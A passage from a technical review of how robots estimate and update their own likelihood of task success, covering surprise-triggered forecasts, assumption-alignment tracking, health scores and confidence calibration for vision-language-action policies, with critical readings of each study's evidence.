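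A second experiment tested whether self-confidence could rise as well as fall. The robot now had a single goal, so it couldn't avoid a hard route by choosing another goal. In one condition, it started on an empty map, and obstacles appeared at step 10 and disappeared at step 30. In the other, it started among obstacles, which disappeared at step 10, and new ones appeared at step 30. The researchers ran each condition 100 times and recorded the robot's self-confidence at the start and after each change.

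Self-confidence was higher on whichever map was easier at the time, and the difference between the two conditions was significant at all three stages. The surprise index is low both when the robot sees many more craters than predicted and when it sees far fewer, so the robot needed the new rollouts to determine whether its confidence should rise or fall. An increase in confidence can be as useful to an operator as a decrease, because it may mean that the robot no longer needs help.

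The difference was clearest at the start, when the robot had a complete map. It was less clear later, probably in part because the robot had to discover each change with a sensor that covered only part of the grid. After the obstacles disappeared, for example, its world model could still contain those beyond sensor range.

The estimate moved in the right direction, but these results don't show whether its values were accurate. The researchers compared self-confidence between easy and hard maps, but didn't check it against the share of deliveries that succeeded at each level of confidence.

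### Model quality in simulation and on a real robot

In 2024, Conlon and colleagues tested the surprise check separately from the forecast. A robot drove along fixed waypoints under three conditions, with 20 runs of each. In the first, the route crossed an area that disturbed the robot's motion, and the world model included that area. In the second, the world model lacked it. In the third, an obstacle missing from the world model blocked the route.

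The researchers ran the test in simulation and then on a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled research robot. The simulated disturbance halved the robot's speed and added random errors to its velocity. For the real robot, they used uneven sandbags as the disturbance and a cardboard box as the obstacle. Cameras around the room tracked the real robot's position, and printed markers on the obstacles told it what they were, so errors in localization and recognition played little part. The mean MQA in each condition was:

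| Condition | Simulation | Jackal |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance included in the world model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Disturbance missing from the world model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Unexpected obstacle | 0.08 | 0.26 |

All the differences within each column were statistically significant. The order was the same in both settings, which is good evidence that the measure responds to gaps in the world model on a real robot. But the differences were much smaller on the Jackal, especially for the sandbags.

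The averages near 0.9 suggest that the predictions were much wider than the real scatter, since a correctly calibrated model could not have averaged more than 0.5. Even when the Jackal had no information about the sandbags, its mean MQA was 0.60, still above that limit.

With the 1 m minimum spread, an index of 0.60 corresponds to an error of about half a metre, and an index of 0.05 to one of almost 2 m. The whole drive was about 4 m long, so a trigger set at 0.05 might not have fired on the sandbags. That would do no harm if the robot had time to spare, but it would leave the estimate out of date if the deadline was close.

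The choice of three monitored variables also had little effect on this test. The robot drove across a floor, so its height hardly changed, and any surprise had to come from its two horizontal coordinates. The researchers did not test other sets of variables, and they leave the choice to future work.

### Choosing the threshold

The researchers tested the full algorithm in simulation on a harder route, with a disturbed area followed by a wall. The world model initially contained neither, but the robot could sense both from 2 m away and add them. The researchers tried thresholds of 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1. For comparison, they also recomputed the forecast at every time step, which they called the ground truth. This forecast was high at first, fell after about 20 seconds when the robot met the disturbed area, and dropped to nearly zero after about 40 seconds when the robot met the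 wall.

As the threshold rose, the error between the robot's latest estimate and the reference fell (r = −0.75), and the share of the task spent computing rose (r = 0.86). Both results follow almost directly from the design, because a higher threshold leads to more reassessments, and each one takes time and brings the estimate back into line with the reference. The correlations therefore confirm a trade-off, but they don't show the threshold beyond which more computing stops being worthwhile.

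The researchers judged a threshold close to zero to be a good compromise. They suggest that designers set it higher for a Mars rover, where missing an unexpected event could have serious consequences, and lower for a food delivery robot, where unnecessary reassessments would cause delays. For the later demonstration they chose 0.05, which lies between the two lowest values in the experiment.

A designer can't simply copy the 0.1 threshold to another robot, because its effect depends on how wide the predictions are. If the predictions had matched the real scatter, applying the threshold to three independent coordinates would have triggered a reassessment on about 27% of ordinary checks. With a mean MQA of 0.88, it would seldom trigger one on an ordinary run. A team that improved its world model and narrowed the predictions would have to choose the threshold again, or it might see many more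 false triggers.

The error measure compares the robot's confidence with the same forecast computed more often from the same world model, not with whether the robot succeeded. Every run was bound to fail because a wall blocked the robot's way from the start and there was no way around it. But the world model didn't contain the wall during the first part of the drive, so the reference was high and a robot that reported high confidence counted as accurate. The experiment therefore measures how much error comes from reassessing less often, but it can't show how well self-confidence predicts success.

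The 60-second target in this experiment covered only driving time, so the robot's self-confidence did not account for reassessments, which took an average of 46.17 seconds each. An operator waiting for a delivery would have to count both driving and reassessment time.

### The demonstration with an operator

The demonstration used the Jackal and the cardboard box again, with a 100-second limit that included computing time. In each of the ten runs, the planner generated a different set of waypoints between the same start and goal. The operator saw a map, live video, the mission time, the two self-assessment scores as labels, and the robot's position, orientation and next waypoint. The operator could drive the robot with a game controller and press a button to request a new forecast at any time.

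When a robot reassesses its mission depends on which variables it monitors. Here, the camera detected the box, the robot stopped, and the software then added a matching obstacle to the world model, but none of this started a new forecast. The robot reassessed only once it had fallen far enough behind its predicted position. If it had monitored the number of obstacles in view, as the 2023 delivery robot did, it could have reassessed as soon as the box appeared.

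After the operator drove the robot around the box and handed back control, the robot made another forecast before continuing. This second forecast is useful because it shows the operator whether the intervention solved the problem.

The operator was the paper's first author, who understood the algorithm and knew what the test involved. Every run included the reports, so the demonstration can't show whether they led to better or faster decisions. The operator might have been able to see from the video feed alone that a box had stopped the robot. Taking control was the right response every time, since the robot could not steer around anything. In a real mission, an operator would sometimes have to decide whether a low score justified an interruption, but the demonstration included no such case. The researchers describe the demonstration as a proof of concept and call for full studies with other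 people.

### Later work and user studies

In the 2025 aircraft paper, Conlon and colleagues applied the outcome assessment to a simulated fixed-wing drone with a learned world model. The drone had 60 seconds to visit as many of six targets as possible, in either calm air or a wind of about 7 m per second. Before launch, the team ran 25 rollouts for each condition and computed the score for a range of targets.

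The drone almost always visited three targets in calm air, but in wind it visited between none and four, with an average of 2.5. If an operator asked for at least three targets, the report would be "very good confidence" in calm air but only an even chance in wind. For four targets, the report would be "very bad confidence" in both. The score reflects how much less predictable the drone was in wind, as well as the small drop in its average from 3 to 2.5.

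The simulations took 46.7 seconds and the analysis of the results took about 0.0005 seconds. Once a robot has run its simulations, it can therefore answer many questions about different outcomes and targets in almost no extra time. A supervisor could ask about battery level, arrival time and the number of targets without waiting for new simulations for each question.

The drone assessed itself only before launch. Extending the event-triggered method to it would be difficult, because a ground robot can stop while it runs a forecast but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. The researchers mention reusing earlier rollouts as one way to save time, but they caution that the changes during flight that a reassessment has to account for could also make those rollouts invalid.

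This group's best published evidence on how people use the reports comes from the 2022 study, which also tested only forecasts made before a task. Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid with craters and debris. Participants could drive the robot themselves, let it drive, or abort the task. Some saw a report the robot had computed from 100 simulations, others saw a report chosen at random, and everyone completed some tasks without a report.

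Teams failed significantly less often with computed reports than with none. They also aborted more tasks, so some of the reduction in failures may have come from people giving up on difficult runs. Aborting could still be a good use of the information, since participants lost five bonus points for a failure and three for an abort. Their ratings of trust in the robot rose slightly, but not significantly.

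The comparison left out the random reports, so it doesn't show whether people benefited from accurate information or became more careful when they saw any report. The test also treated 904 tasks as independent observations, although each participant completed several. One person's tasks tend to have similar outcomes, and ignoring this can make a result look more certain than it is.

A more direct test would have people other than the researchers supervise a robot that updates its self-confidence as it works. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, a project page by the same group, describes such a study. In it, 21 participants did other tasks while working with a real ground robot that was exploring an area. The researchers wanted to know whether updated reports would help people decide when to attend to the robot. They promise further information but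 give no results on the page.

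## Updating the estimate continuously from checked assumptions and progress

Assumption-alignment tracking (AAT) revises a robot's self-confidence at every time step, so it needs no trigger. It finds moments in earlier runs that resemble the present one and corrects the planner's forecast based on how long those runs took. It runs no simulations, unlike the method of Conlon and colleagues, which uses a quick statistical test to decide when to run new ones. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues tried AAT on a simulated navigation robot in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits* (2022). *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account.

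Every algorithm in a robot works well only when certain assumptions hold. A mapping program may assume that the camera image has little noise, and a path planner may assume that nothing moves except the robot. In AAT, the designer lists these assumptions and writes a small program, called an assumption checker, to test each one while the robot works. The navigation robot had 23 checkers, which covered its camera, surroundings, wheels and software output, including whether its map stayed consistent from one image to the next.

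Some assumptions are hard to test, and designers overlook others. For example, the team wrote no checker for the position of the overhead camera. Progress checkers fill some of these gaps because they measure how the task is going, whatever the cause. For the navigation robot, they measured its average speed so far and the share of the distance it had covered.

A checker's output can flicker, so the robot smooths it:

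f(t) = 0.3 f(t − 1) + 0.7 v(t),

where v(t) is the new reading and f(t) the smoothed one. If a checker switches from 0 to 1 and stays there, the smoothed value goes to 0.7, then 0.91, then 0.97. The smoothing therefore delays the robot's response by only two or three updates. Progress measures get no smoothing because they already combine many observations.

### From past runs to a probability

The robot estimates its finishing time as

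t + R × η,

where t is the time elapsed, R is the planner's estimate of the remaining time if everything works normally, and η is a correction. For the navigation robot, R was 4 seconds for each segment of the planned path, plus 1.2 times the path length divided by top speed. A path of four segments and 20 m, at 1 m per second, gives 16 + 24 = 40 seconds.

The corrections come from recorded runs. Suppose that 30 seconds into an old run, the planner predicted 50 more seconds, but the run took another 75. The correction for that moment is 75/50, or 1.5. The robot stores it with the checker values from the same moment. During a new task, it looks up the stored moments whose checker values are closest to the current ones (15 of them in the 2022 study) and gives closer ones more weight.

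Take a robot that is 60 seconds into its task, with 40 seconds to go according to the planner. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose it uses only three neighbours:

| Correction | Weight | Estimated finishing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 60 + 40 × 1.0 = 100 s |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 60 + 40 × 1.5 = 120 s |
| 2.5 | 0.2 | 60 + 40 × 2.5 = 160 s |

If the time limit is 130 seconds, the neighbours with corrections of 1.0 and 1.5 predict success, and the robot adds their weights to get a success probability of 0.8. If the operator shortens the limit to 110 seconds, the robot only has to redo the sum, and the probability drops to 0.5.

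The 2022 version multiplied the whole predicted time, t + R, by the correction. This causes problems late in a task because it also scales the time that has already passed. Suppose that 10 seconds into a past run, the planner expected 90 more, and the run took 190 seconds in all. The 2022 correction is 1.9, so the robot in the example, already 60 seconds into its task, would expect to finish at 190 seconds. With the later formula, the correction is 2 and the estimate is 140 seconds.

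### Accuracy when conditions stay the same

Cao and colleagues tested the method on three robots. The navigation robot had to reach its charger within a time limit while they added camera noise or distortion and changed the speed or drift of its wheels. They ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, used the runs from two mazes as the method's past cases, and tested it on the other two. Runs with more violated assumptions per unit of time took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89.

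The second robot moved through a grid maze modeled as a Markov chain, in which each move succeeds with a certain probability. It planned its route from a possibly inaccurate description of the maze. The past cases came from mazes that matched the description or differed from it in one respect, and the test cases came from mazes that differed in two. The third robot was a real Sawyer arm that had 300 seconds to arrange nine blocks on a table. Its past cases were 30 runs, 20 with altered camera settings, and the test used 30 more runs with the same mix of settings.

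The main measure of accuracy is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a successful run gets a higher score than a failed one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. In all three tasks, AUC was high by halfway through the allowed time. For the navigation robot and the arm, it was high much earlier, probably because their overhead cameras showed the whole scene and the checkers could find a problem before it slowed the robot down. The maze robot sensed only its immediate surroundings and had to move before it could discover that its description was wrong.

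Early in a run, assumption checkers separated successes from failures better than progress checkers did. This is expected because a robot that has barely started has made little progress to measure.

### When conditions change partway through

In the runs described so far, the faults did not change during the task. The researchers also tested six scenarios in which something did change. They computed the probability of success from the assumption checkers alone, the progress checkers alone, and both together.

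| Change | Assumption checkers | Progress checkers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation: camera noise begins at 60 s | Fell at once | Fell after a long delay | Fell at a speed in between |
| Navigation: camera noise ends at 60 s | Rose almost at once | Rose after a long delay | Rose almost at once, but by less |
| Navigation: wheel damage at 60 s | Fell after a long delay | Fell after a long delay | Fell after a long delay |
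| Maze: new walls at step 15 | Fell at step 16, recovered after step 18, responded to collisions at step 36 | Fell sharply after step 29 | Responded to the walls and to the collisions |
| Sawyer: camera settings altered at 54 s | Fell quickly | Fell quickly | Fell quickly |
| Sawyer: person stops moving the blocks at 60 s | Predicted success throughout the interference | Predicted failure by 30–40 s, recovered slowly | Predicted failure by 30–40 s, recovered sooner |

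Progress checkers respond slowly because they average over the whole run. If a robot drives at 1 m per second for a minute and then stops, its average speed is still 0.75 m per second 20 seconds after the stop and takes a minute to halve. This makes the checker slow to detect a new fault after a good start or a repair after a bad one.

The maze run shows why a designer would still want them. One checker detected the new walls a single step after they appeared, but the robot was still getting closer to its goal, and within two steps this progress outweighed the warning. After step 29 the robot began hitting a wall repeatedly. No assumption checker covered collisions, so the estimate based on those checkers did not respond until step 36. The progress checkers included a collision count, which lowered the estimate based on them much sooner. The total number of violations would not have revealed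 the new walls, because another checker stopped reporting a violation just as they appeared, leaving the total unchanged.

In the block experiment, a person moved each block away as the arm reached for it. The past runs contained nothing like this, and the checker that should have detected movement in the environment didn't work properly. Only the failed grasps revealed the problem. When the person stopped, the arm finished in less than 100 seconds, well within its limit. The forecast of failure was therefore wrong, though it would have been right if the interference had continued. Conditions were constant in all the past runs, so the estimate predicts only whether the robot will succeed if current conditions continue.

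The most worrying result came from wheel damage that made the robot drive in circles whenever it tried to go straight. The checkers detected the violations, but the robot went on predicting success for a substantial time. The drift was at least twice as strong as any in its past runs, so the nearest cases were runs with milder drift, in many of which the robot had presumably reached the charger. The method always finds neighbours, however poor the match. In the navigation study, a neighbour's weight before scaling was 5 minus its distance, or zero if that was negative, plus 0.5. If all 15 neighbours are more than 5 away, they get equal weight, and the resulting probability doesn't show that the robot has never been in such a situation.

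In an ordinary run of the block task, by contrast, the lighting changed slightly by accident after 20 seconds, and the checkers for brightness and table state detected violations. The predicted probability of success stayed high because similar past runs had ended well, and the arm finished in just under a minute. A rule that raised an alarm at any violated assumption would have interrupted the run unnecessarily.

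The paper plots one run for each of the six scenarios. The plots make the mechanism clear, but single runs can't establish the typical delay in seconds or how often the estimate would fall when nothing important had changed.

### Predicting whether the estimate is right

One response to the wheel problem is to detect unfamiliar conditions separately. *Proficiency Self-Assessment without Breaking the Robot* (Cao, Crandall and colleagues, 2023) describes detectors trained only on checker values from normal runs, because making a real robot fail on purpose is expensive and risky. The detectors distinguished normal from abnormal conditions with an AUC of about 0.96 in navigation and up to 0.93 for the Sawyer arm. In one run, the anomaly score jumped when camera noise began after 60 seconds. Such a detector would probably have caught the damaged wheel too, but it could not have predicted whether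 the robot would be late.

Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, went further in 2023 with a second-level assessment, which estimates the probability that the first prediction of success or failure is correct. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, computes it from four quantities:

- the average distance to the nearest past cases,
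- the probability the robot gave to its predicted outcome,
- the elapsed time as a share of the predicted total time,
- the share of the task already completed.

In the example with three neighbours, the probability of success is 0.8 and the weighted average finishing time is 118 seconds, so about 51% of that time has elapsed. If even the nearest past cases were very distant from the current one, the second-level assessment could mark this prediction as doubtful.

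The study also measured calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and how often the outcome occurred. For comparison, it included a first-level model with extra past cases and Platt calibration, a standard method that fits a curve from stated probabilities to observed success rates.

| Model | Navigation AUC | Navigation calibration error | Sawyer AUC | Sawyer calibration error |
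|---|---|---|---|---|
| First level | 0.916 | 9.2% | 0.774 | 24.4% |
| First level, extra data | 0.985 | 3.9% | 0.886 | 17.1% |
| First level, Platt calibration | 0.911 | 0.7% | 0.774 | 1.8% |
| Second level | 0.939 | 0.7% | 0.948 | 2.6% |

The first-level assessment for the Sawyer arm was off by an average of 24 percentage points, so an operator who read "0.8" could not take it to mean eight chances in ten. The second-level assessment had a much smaller error, but so did Platt calibration, which is far simpler.

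The first-level AUC measures how well the robot ranks successful runs above failed ones, while the second-level AUC measures how well it ranks correct predictions above incorrect ones. The arm's increase in AUC from 0.774 to 0.948 therefore doesn't mean that it became that much better at predicting success. In navigation, giving the extra data to the original model produced the highest AUC in the table. A team with more recorded runs should probably add them to the first level and recalibrate before building a second level.

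Removing the distance to past cases lowered the second-level AUC from 0.939 to 0.913 in navigation and from 0.948 to 0.912 for the arm. The study did not include the obvious next test, the run with the damaged wheel.

### Robot vitals: a health signal without a forecast

A robot can also monitor its condition without predicting how the task will end. Ramesh, Stolkin and Chiou (2022), in *Robot Vitals and Robot Health*, took the idea from hospitals, where nurses combine pulse, temperature and other vital signs into one score. Their five vitals for a wheeled robot are:

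- how fast it is approaching its goal,
- sudden jolts,
- growing disagreement between two estimates of its position,
- its speed,
- noise in its laser scanner.

A formula turns each vital into a probability that the robot is "suffering", meaning that its performance has degraded badly. The formulas respond within seconds; the one for speed reaches 0.5 after the robot has stood still for 2.5 seconds and about 0.9 after 4 seconds. The robot combines the five probabilities into one, P, and computes its health as the sum of P log P over a period of time, so lower values mean worse health.

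In the printed formula, P log P is lowest when P is about 0.37 and returns to zero when P is 1, so a robot whose performance was certainly degraded would score as well as one whose performance certainly wasn't. Health did fall as conditions got worse in the experiments, so P may not often have reached the range where the score rises again. The formula is worth checking before reusing the score.

In 150 simulated runs with rough terrain, laser noise or both, average health had a rank correlation of −0.93 with the time the robot took. In 42 runs on a real Husky robot, using only four of the vitals, the correlation was −0.77. Some of this correlation follows from the design, because the health score partly measures stopping, and a robot that keeps stopping takes longer.

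These correlations are between a run's average health and its duration, so they don't show that health at a given moment predicts the outcome. In the easiest condition on the real robot, health dipped between 20 and 30 seconds as the robot slowed to plan a way around obstacles, then recovered. The score also doesn't account for the deadline, so a robot stuck for five seconds has the same health whether it has a minute to spare or none.

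Health scores still affect what operators do. In the user study *Robot Health Indicator* (2023), operators spent longer driving unhealthy robots by hand when the screen showed a health bar. But the share of time that the robots were unhealthy didn't differ significantly with and without the bar, and some participants were slightly confused about what it meant.

### The cost of writing checkers

Designers have to write all these checkers. For the navigation robot, AAT took more than 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the mapping, planning and control software. Gautam and colleagues found that a designer could leave many checkers out, since the camera checkers alone separated success from failure nearly as well as the full set. But every combination of faults in that experiment included a camera fault, so a robot with worn wheels and a clean camera might need a different selection.

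The effort of tracking assumptions lets a robot explain its estimates, which a surprise index alone can't do. In *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2024), Cao, Crandall and Goodrich had a simulated block-arranging robot recompute its probability of success with one assumption switched. At one point the robot reported a probability of 0.05 and said it would be 0.75 if it could grip the blocks it needed to place. A few steps later that assumption was satisfied, and the probability rose to about 0.75. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and have yet to test them on other people.

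Software might take over some of the work of writing checkers. In *Automated Feature Engineering for Contextual Bandits via AATention Transfer Learning*, Pedersen and Crandall (2025) trained a neural network to produce checker values for new problems, but they tested it on games and currency trading rather than on robots.

In *iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes the checks for a simulated TIAGo, a mobile robot with one arm. The model works from a text file that describes the robot's body, sensors and software, and lists what remains unknown. For example, the file distinguishes a gripper that has finished closing from one that is holding something. This robot had no sensor to detect a held object, so the file lists whether the gripper is holding one as unknown.

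Before acting, the model checks whether the robot has seen the object and has the functions the task needs. If either check fails, it reports that it is blocked. The model writes these checks into the program that controls the robot. When a run exposes a false assumption, the model revises the program, adding a check that stays in place for later tasks.

With the file, the model took 50.4 minutes to produce a working program for putting a drink can on a sofa. Without it, the model had failed all 19 grasp attempts when it reached the 110-minute limit. Each condition was run only once, so chance could account for part of the gap. The experiment measured how quickly the model built a working program and did not test whether it judged the robot's abilities correctly. The system gives no success probability, so an operator would learn that a task was blocked but not that it had become risky.

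### Past runs or a world model

To use AAT, a design team needs checkers and recorded runs with known outcomes, including a fair number that went badly. Comparing 25 checker values with some 22,000 stored moments takes about half a million subtractions, which an ordinary processor can do in milliseconds. Triggered simulation needs a world model good enough to forecast the rest of the task, and enough time to run it. One reassessment in the ground-robot experiments took about 46 seconds.

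Israelsen and colleagues doubt that designers can capture all the assumptions behind a complex robot, since there may be a staggering number. They also point out that a robot can be saved by luck. For example, their doughnut truck might escape the motorcycle gang because the motorcycles break down. AAT partly addresses these concerns by learning from past runs how much a violation matters and by using progress checkers to catch problems that the listed assumptions miss. The collisions in the maze and the moved blocks show that this can work, though the response is slower.

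The better choice depends mainly on how often the robot repeats its task. An arm that sorts similar parts every day soon collects thousands of examples, including some affected by dirty lenses and poor lighting, which few simulators reproduce. A rescue robot in a collapsed building has no such record, but if its world model includes the debris ahead, simulation can show that the route is blocked even though the robot has never met that obstacle.

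Cao and colleagues suggest adding simulation-based measures of self-confidence to the progress checkers. A robot could also rely on past runs while close matches exist, and run the slower simulations only when the nearest case differs greatly from the current one. AAT failed under that condition with the damaged wheel.

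## Confidence during execution in robots driven by learned policies

A vision-language-action policy is a learned controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The same policy can attempt many tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate or opening a drawer, without separate programming for each. Some newer policies include a world model, but many go straight from images to actions without predicting what the robot should see next. Without predictions to compare with its observations, the robot can't compute a surprise index, and it can't simulate the rest of its task. Assumption checkers are also hard to supply, because a designer would have to write them for every instruction someone might give.

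Researchers therefore look for signs of trouble in the policy itself. They use the probabilities it assigns to its actions, the consistency of its plans, or its internal features, which are the numbers its neural network computes when turning an image into an action.

### Failure scores and calibrated confidence

A failure score ranks runs by how likely they are to fail, but its values have no fixed meaning. One version of the failure detector in *SAFE* (2025) adds a number between 0 and 1 to its score at every step, so the score might be 12 after 40 steps. An operator can't tell from that number alone whether to take over. Calibrated confidence is a probability of success, so about 80% of the runs with a confidence of 0.8 should succeed.

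A method can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Suppose a robot makes ten runs and eight succeed. One forecast gives every run a confidence of 0.8. A second gives 0.9 to seven of the successful runs and 0.4 to the eighth success and both failures.

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of runs with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The constant forecast has one group with a confidence of 0.8 and a success rate of 80%, so its error is 0. In the second forecast, all seven runs at 0.9 succeeded (a gap of 0.1) and one of the three runs at 0.4 succeeded (a gap of 0.07), so its error is 0.09.

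The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Failure AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the work on assumption checkers, with ties counting half. The second forecast correctly ranks 14 of the 16 pairs of one failed and one successful run and ties on the other two, so it scores 15/16.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | Failure AUROC |
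|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 for every run | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 or 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.075 | 0.94 |

The constant forecast looks perfectly calibrated because calibration error compares only group averages, and all its runs are in one group. Yet it doesn't show which runs will fail. An operator who takes over whenever confidence drops below 0.5 would never step in with the constant forecast, but would step in three times with the second forecast and catch both failures.

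The Brier score of a constant forecast is also a useful baseline. If the success rate is *p* and the forecast is always *p*, the score is *p*(1 − *p*). Readers can therefore use a test's reported success rate and Brier score to check whether a method did better than always forecasting the success rate.

### Confidence in the next movement

Some policies, such as OpenVLA, choose each part of a movement from a list of discrete values, called tokens, and give every token a probability. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and used the average as a measure of confidence that the whole task would succeed. The reasoning is that a policy in an unfamiliar situation will often give lower probabilities to the tokens it chooses. They tested four policies on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks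 for a robot arm, running each policy 500 times on each set of tasks.

One study tracked how calibration changed during tasks for two versions of OpenVLA on three sets of tasks. In all six combinations, calibration error and the Brier score improved sharply from the start until about halfway, then leveled off or got worse. The gap in average confidence between successful and failed runs also tended to be widest around the middle.

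Early on, the robot has observed little that could distinguish good runs from bad ones. The later decline occurs because the policy's confidence concerns its next movement rather than the outcome of the task. A robot that has knocked a bottle off the table may still be confident about how to move its arm next, even though it can no longer complete the task.

Averaging confidence over the run so far improved the Brier score throughout but generally increased calibration error. The average separated failed runs from successful ones more clearly, but it was still far too high for failed runs.

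These results suggest that a robot should sometimes wait before acting on low confidence. Zollo and Zemel illustrate this with a robot that puts a wine bottle on a rack. Their rule stops the robot if its confidence is in the lowest 10% for that stage of the task and the gripper is near or touching an object. In one run, confidence started low but rose before the robot reached the bottle, and the robot succeeded. In another, confidence rose and then dropped sharply, and the robot knocked the bottle over. The rule can also stop a robot that would have succeeded, since confidence fell below the threshold during the grasp in one successful run.

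The rule depends on knowing how much of the task is complete. Zollo and Zemel calculated this from each run's final length, which a robot doesn't know during the run. A monitor on a working robot would have to estimate progress from elapsed time or camera images.

They also tried to improve the confidence estimate made before the first movement. A language model rewrote each instruction in 20 ways, and they averaged the policy's confidence over the versions. For OpenVLA on one set of tasks, this reduced calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053, but the Brier score only fell from 0.150 to 0.145. The policy succeeded in 82.8% of those runs, so forecasting an 82.8% chance of success every time would have scored 0.142. Averaging brought confidence closer to the overall success rate, but it still predicted individual runs no better than that constant forecast.

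### Consistent actions and steady progress

A robot can have high confidence in every movement even while it stands still or carries out the wrong plan. Sentinel, the monitor Agia (2026) describes in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, therefore checks separately for erratic behavior and lack of progress. Agia tested it on diffusion policies, learned controllers that produce movements by gradually removing noise from random numbers.

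The first check compares each plan with the one before it. These policies plan several actions ahead, carry out the first few, and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 actions and carries out eight, the second half of the old plan covers the same moments as the first half of the new one, and the two should agree if the robot is behaving steadily. Single plans can differ harmlessly, because the policy may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, so Sentinel samples many plans each time and measures the distance between the two sets. It adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds the 95th percentile of the totals from earlier successful runs.

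The second check sends video of the run so far to a vision-language model, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images. The model also receives a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit, and it classifies the robot as failing or not. The time limit matters because a slow robot can look like a stuck one. In a simulated task where two robots closed a box, the model labeled every run a failure when given only one image, but with video it correctly classified 91% of the successful runs. Each answer took about 14 seconds, which Agia considers acceptable because a stalled robot needs help less urgently than one about to hit something.

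In simulated tests where most failures came from lack of progress, the consistency check detected only 44% of them. The two checks together detected 93%, but the false-alarm rate rose by 7 percentage points. Agia then tested a real robot that pushed a chair, using ten successful and ten failed runs. The consistency check detected eight failures, the video check nine, and the combination all ten, with one false alarm. Detecting all ten is encouraging, but with so few runs the true detection rate could still be about 70%.

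Sentinel produces an alarm rather than a probability, so an operator learns that a run looks bad but not how bad.

### Familiarity with successful runs

Policies such as π0.5 have no token probabilities, because they turn random noise into continuous movements through a process called flow matching. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *VLAConf*, estimate confidence from internal features instead, so their method works on both kinds of policy. At each step, the robot does the following:

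1. It takes the internal features that its policy has computed for the current image and instruction, averages each set, and combines them with the positions of its arm and gripper.
2. A small added network scores how unfamiliar this combination is at this stage of the task.
3. The robot combines the scores so far into one number, either their average or their maximum.
4. It converts that number into a probability of success.

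The policy itself is frozen, meaning that its weights don't change while the added network learns.

The unfamiliarity score comes from a network trained on moments from successful demonstrations. Each moment is assigned its own random list of +1s and −1s, like a series of coin flips, and the network learns to predict the list from the moment's features. Because the flips are random, the best prediction for a situation is the average of the lists assigned to it. If the situation occurred once, the network can reproduce its list exactly, and the squared prediction is 1. If it occurred *n* times, the flips partly cancel, and the expected square is 1/*n*. A situation with four examples scores about 0.25, and one with a hundred scores about 0.01.

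The network also receives the step number, because the same situation can be normal at one stage and alarming at another. For example, an open gripper is expected before a grasp, but after the lift it may mean the robot has dropped the object.

For the last step, Huang and colleagues use Platt scaling, the curve-fitting method that Cao and colleagues also tested:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(αu − β)),

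where u is the combined score, and α and β come from a set of runs with known outcomes. If α were 4 and β were 3, a combined score of 0.25 would give a confidence of 0.88 and a score of 1 would give 0.27.

The main tests during execution used the maximum rather than the average. The maximum can't fall during a run, so once the robot loses confidence, it can't regain it. If the robot drops a cup and picks it up again, or an operator solves the problem, its confidence still stays low for the rest of the run. With an average, confidence can recover, but only gradually.

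### How well familiarity predicts failure

Huang and colleagues compared several forecasts for π0.5, made halfway through runs on three sets of LIBERO tasks. One used logistic regression, a simple model trained on π0.5's internal features from runs with known outcomes. Another used DeepSVDD, which measures unfamiliarity.

| Forecast | Calibration error | Brier score | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
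| Constant success rate | 0.017 | 0.094 | 0.500 |
| DeepSVDD | 0.057 | 0.096 | 0.571 |
| Logistic regression | 0.056 | 0.072 | 0.731 |
| VLAConf | 0.062 | 0.068 | 0.876 |

The constant forecast had by far the lowest calibration error but, as in the ten-run example, gave every run the same score. VLAConf had the highest calibration error of the four but ranked runs best. Logistic regression had little training data, because each set of tasks supplied only 50 runs with known outcomes, about five of them failures. VLAConf used the same 50 runs, but only to fit α and β.

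Confidence estimates became more accurate once the robot had started moving. For OpenVLA-OFT, a faster relative of OpenVLA, VLAConf's Brier score (lower is better) fell from 0.161 before the first movement to 0.107 halfway through. Always predicting the success rate for each set of tasks would have scored about 0.163 on average, so the first estimate was hardly better than that, and nearly all the useful information came from watching the run.

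Some of that information may have been the elapsed time. Huang and colleagues set the halfway point of a successful run at half the time it took to succeed. Failed runs presumably lasted until the time limit, so their halfway points would have come later. A network that receives the step number could then recognize some failures from that number alone. Without the step number, the halfway Brier score for OpenVLA-OFT was 0.166, no better than the constant forecast. The network may need to know the stage of the task to judge what the robot sees, as Huang and colleagues argue, or the step number may have revealed the outcome. A forecast based only on the step number would help to separate these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

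On OpenVLA-OFT, the method took 64.9 milliseconds per confidence estimate, compared with 712.9 milliseconds for Zollo and Zemel's averaging over reworded instructions. Most of the 64.9 milliseconds goes to running the policy, which the robot has to do anyway. The gap might be smaller in practice because, as Zollo and Zemel point out, suitable hardware can process the reworded instructions in parallel.

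#### Physical runs

Huang and colleagues also made 151 runs with a real robot arm. They consider the confidence signal informative there, but their own numbers give little support for this. The last column shows the score of a constant forecast at each task's success rate:

| Task | Successes | VLAConf Brier score | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a table | 48 of 50 | 0.053 | 0.038 |
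| Put a toy duck in a cooker | 43 of 53 | 0.155 | 0.153 |
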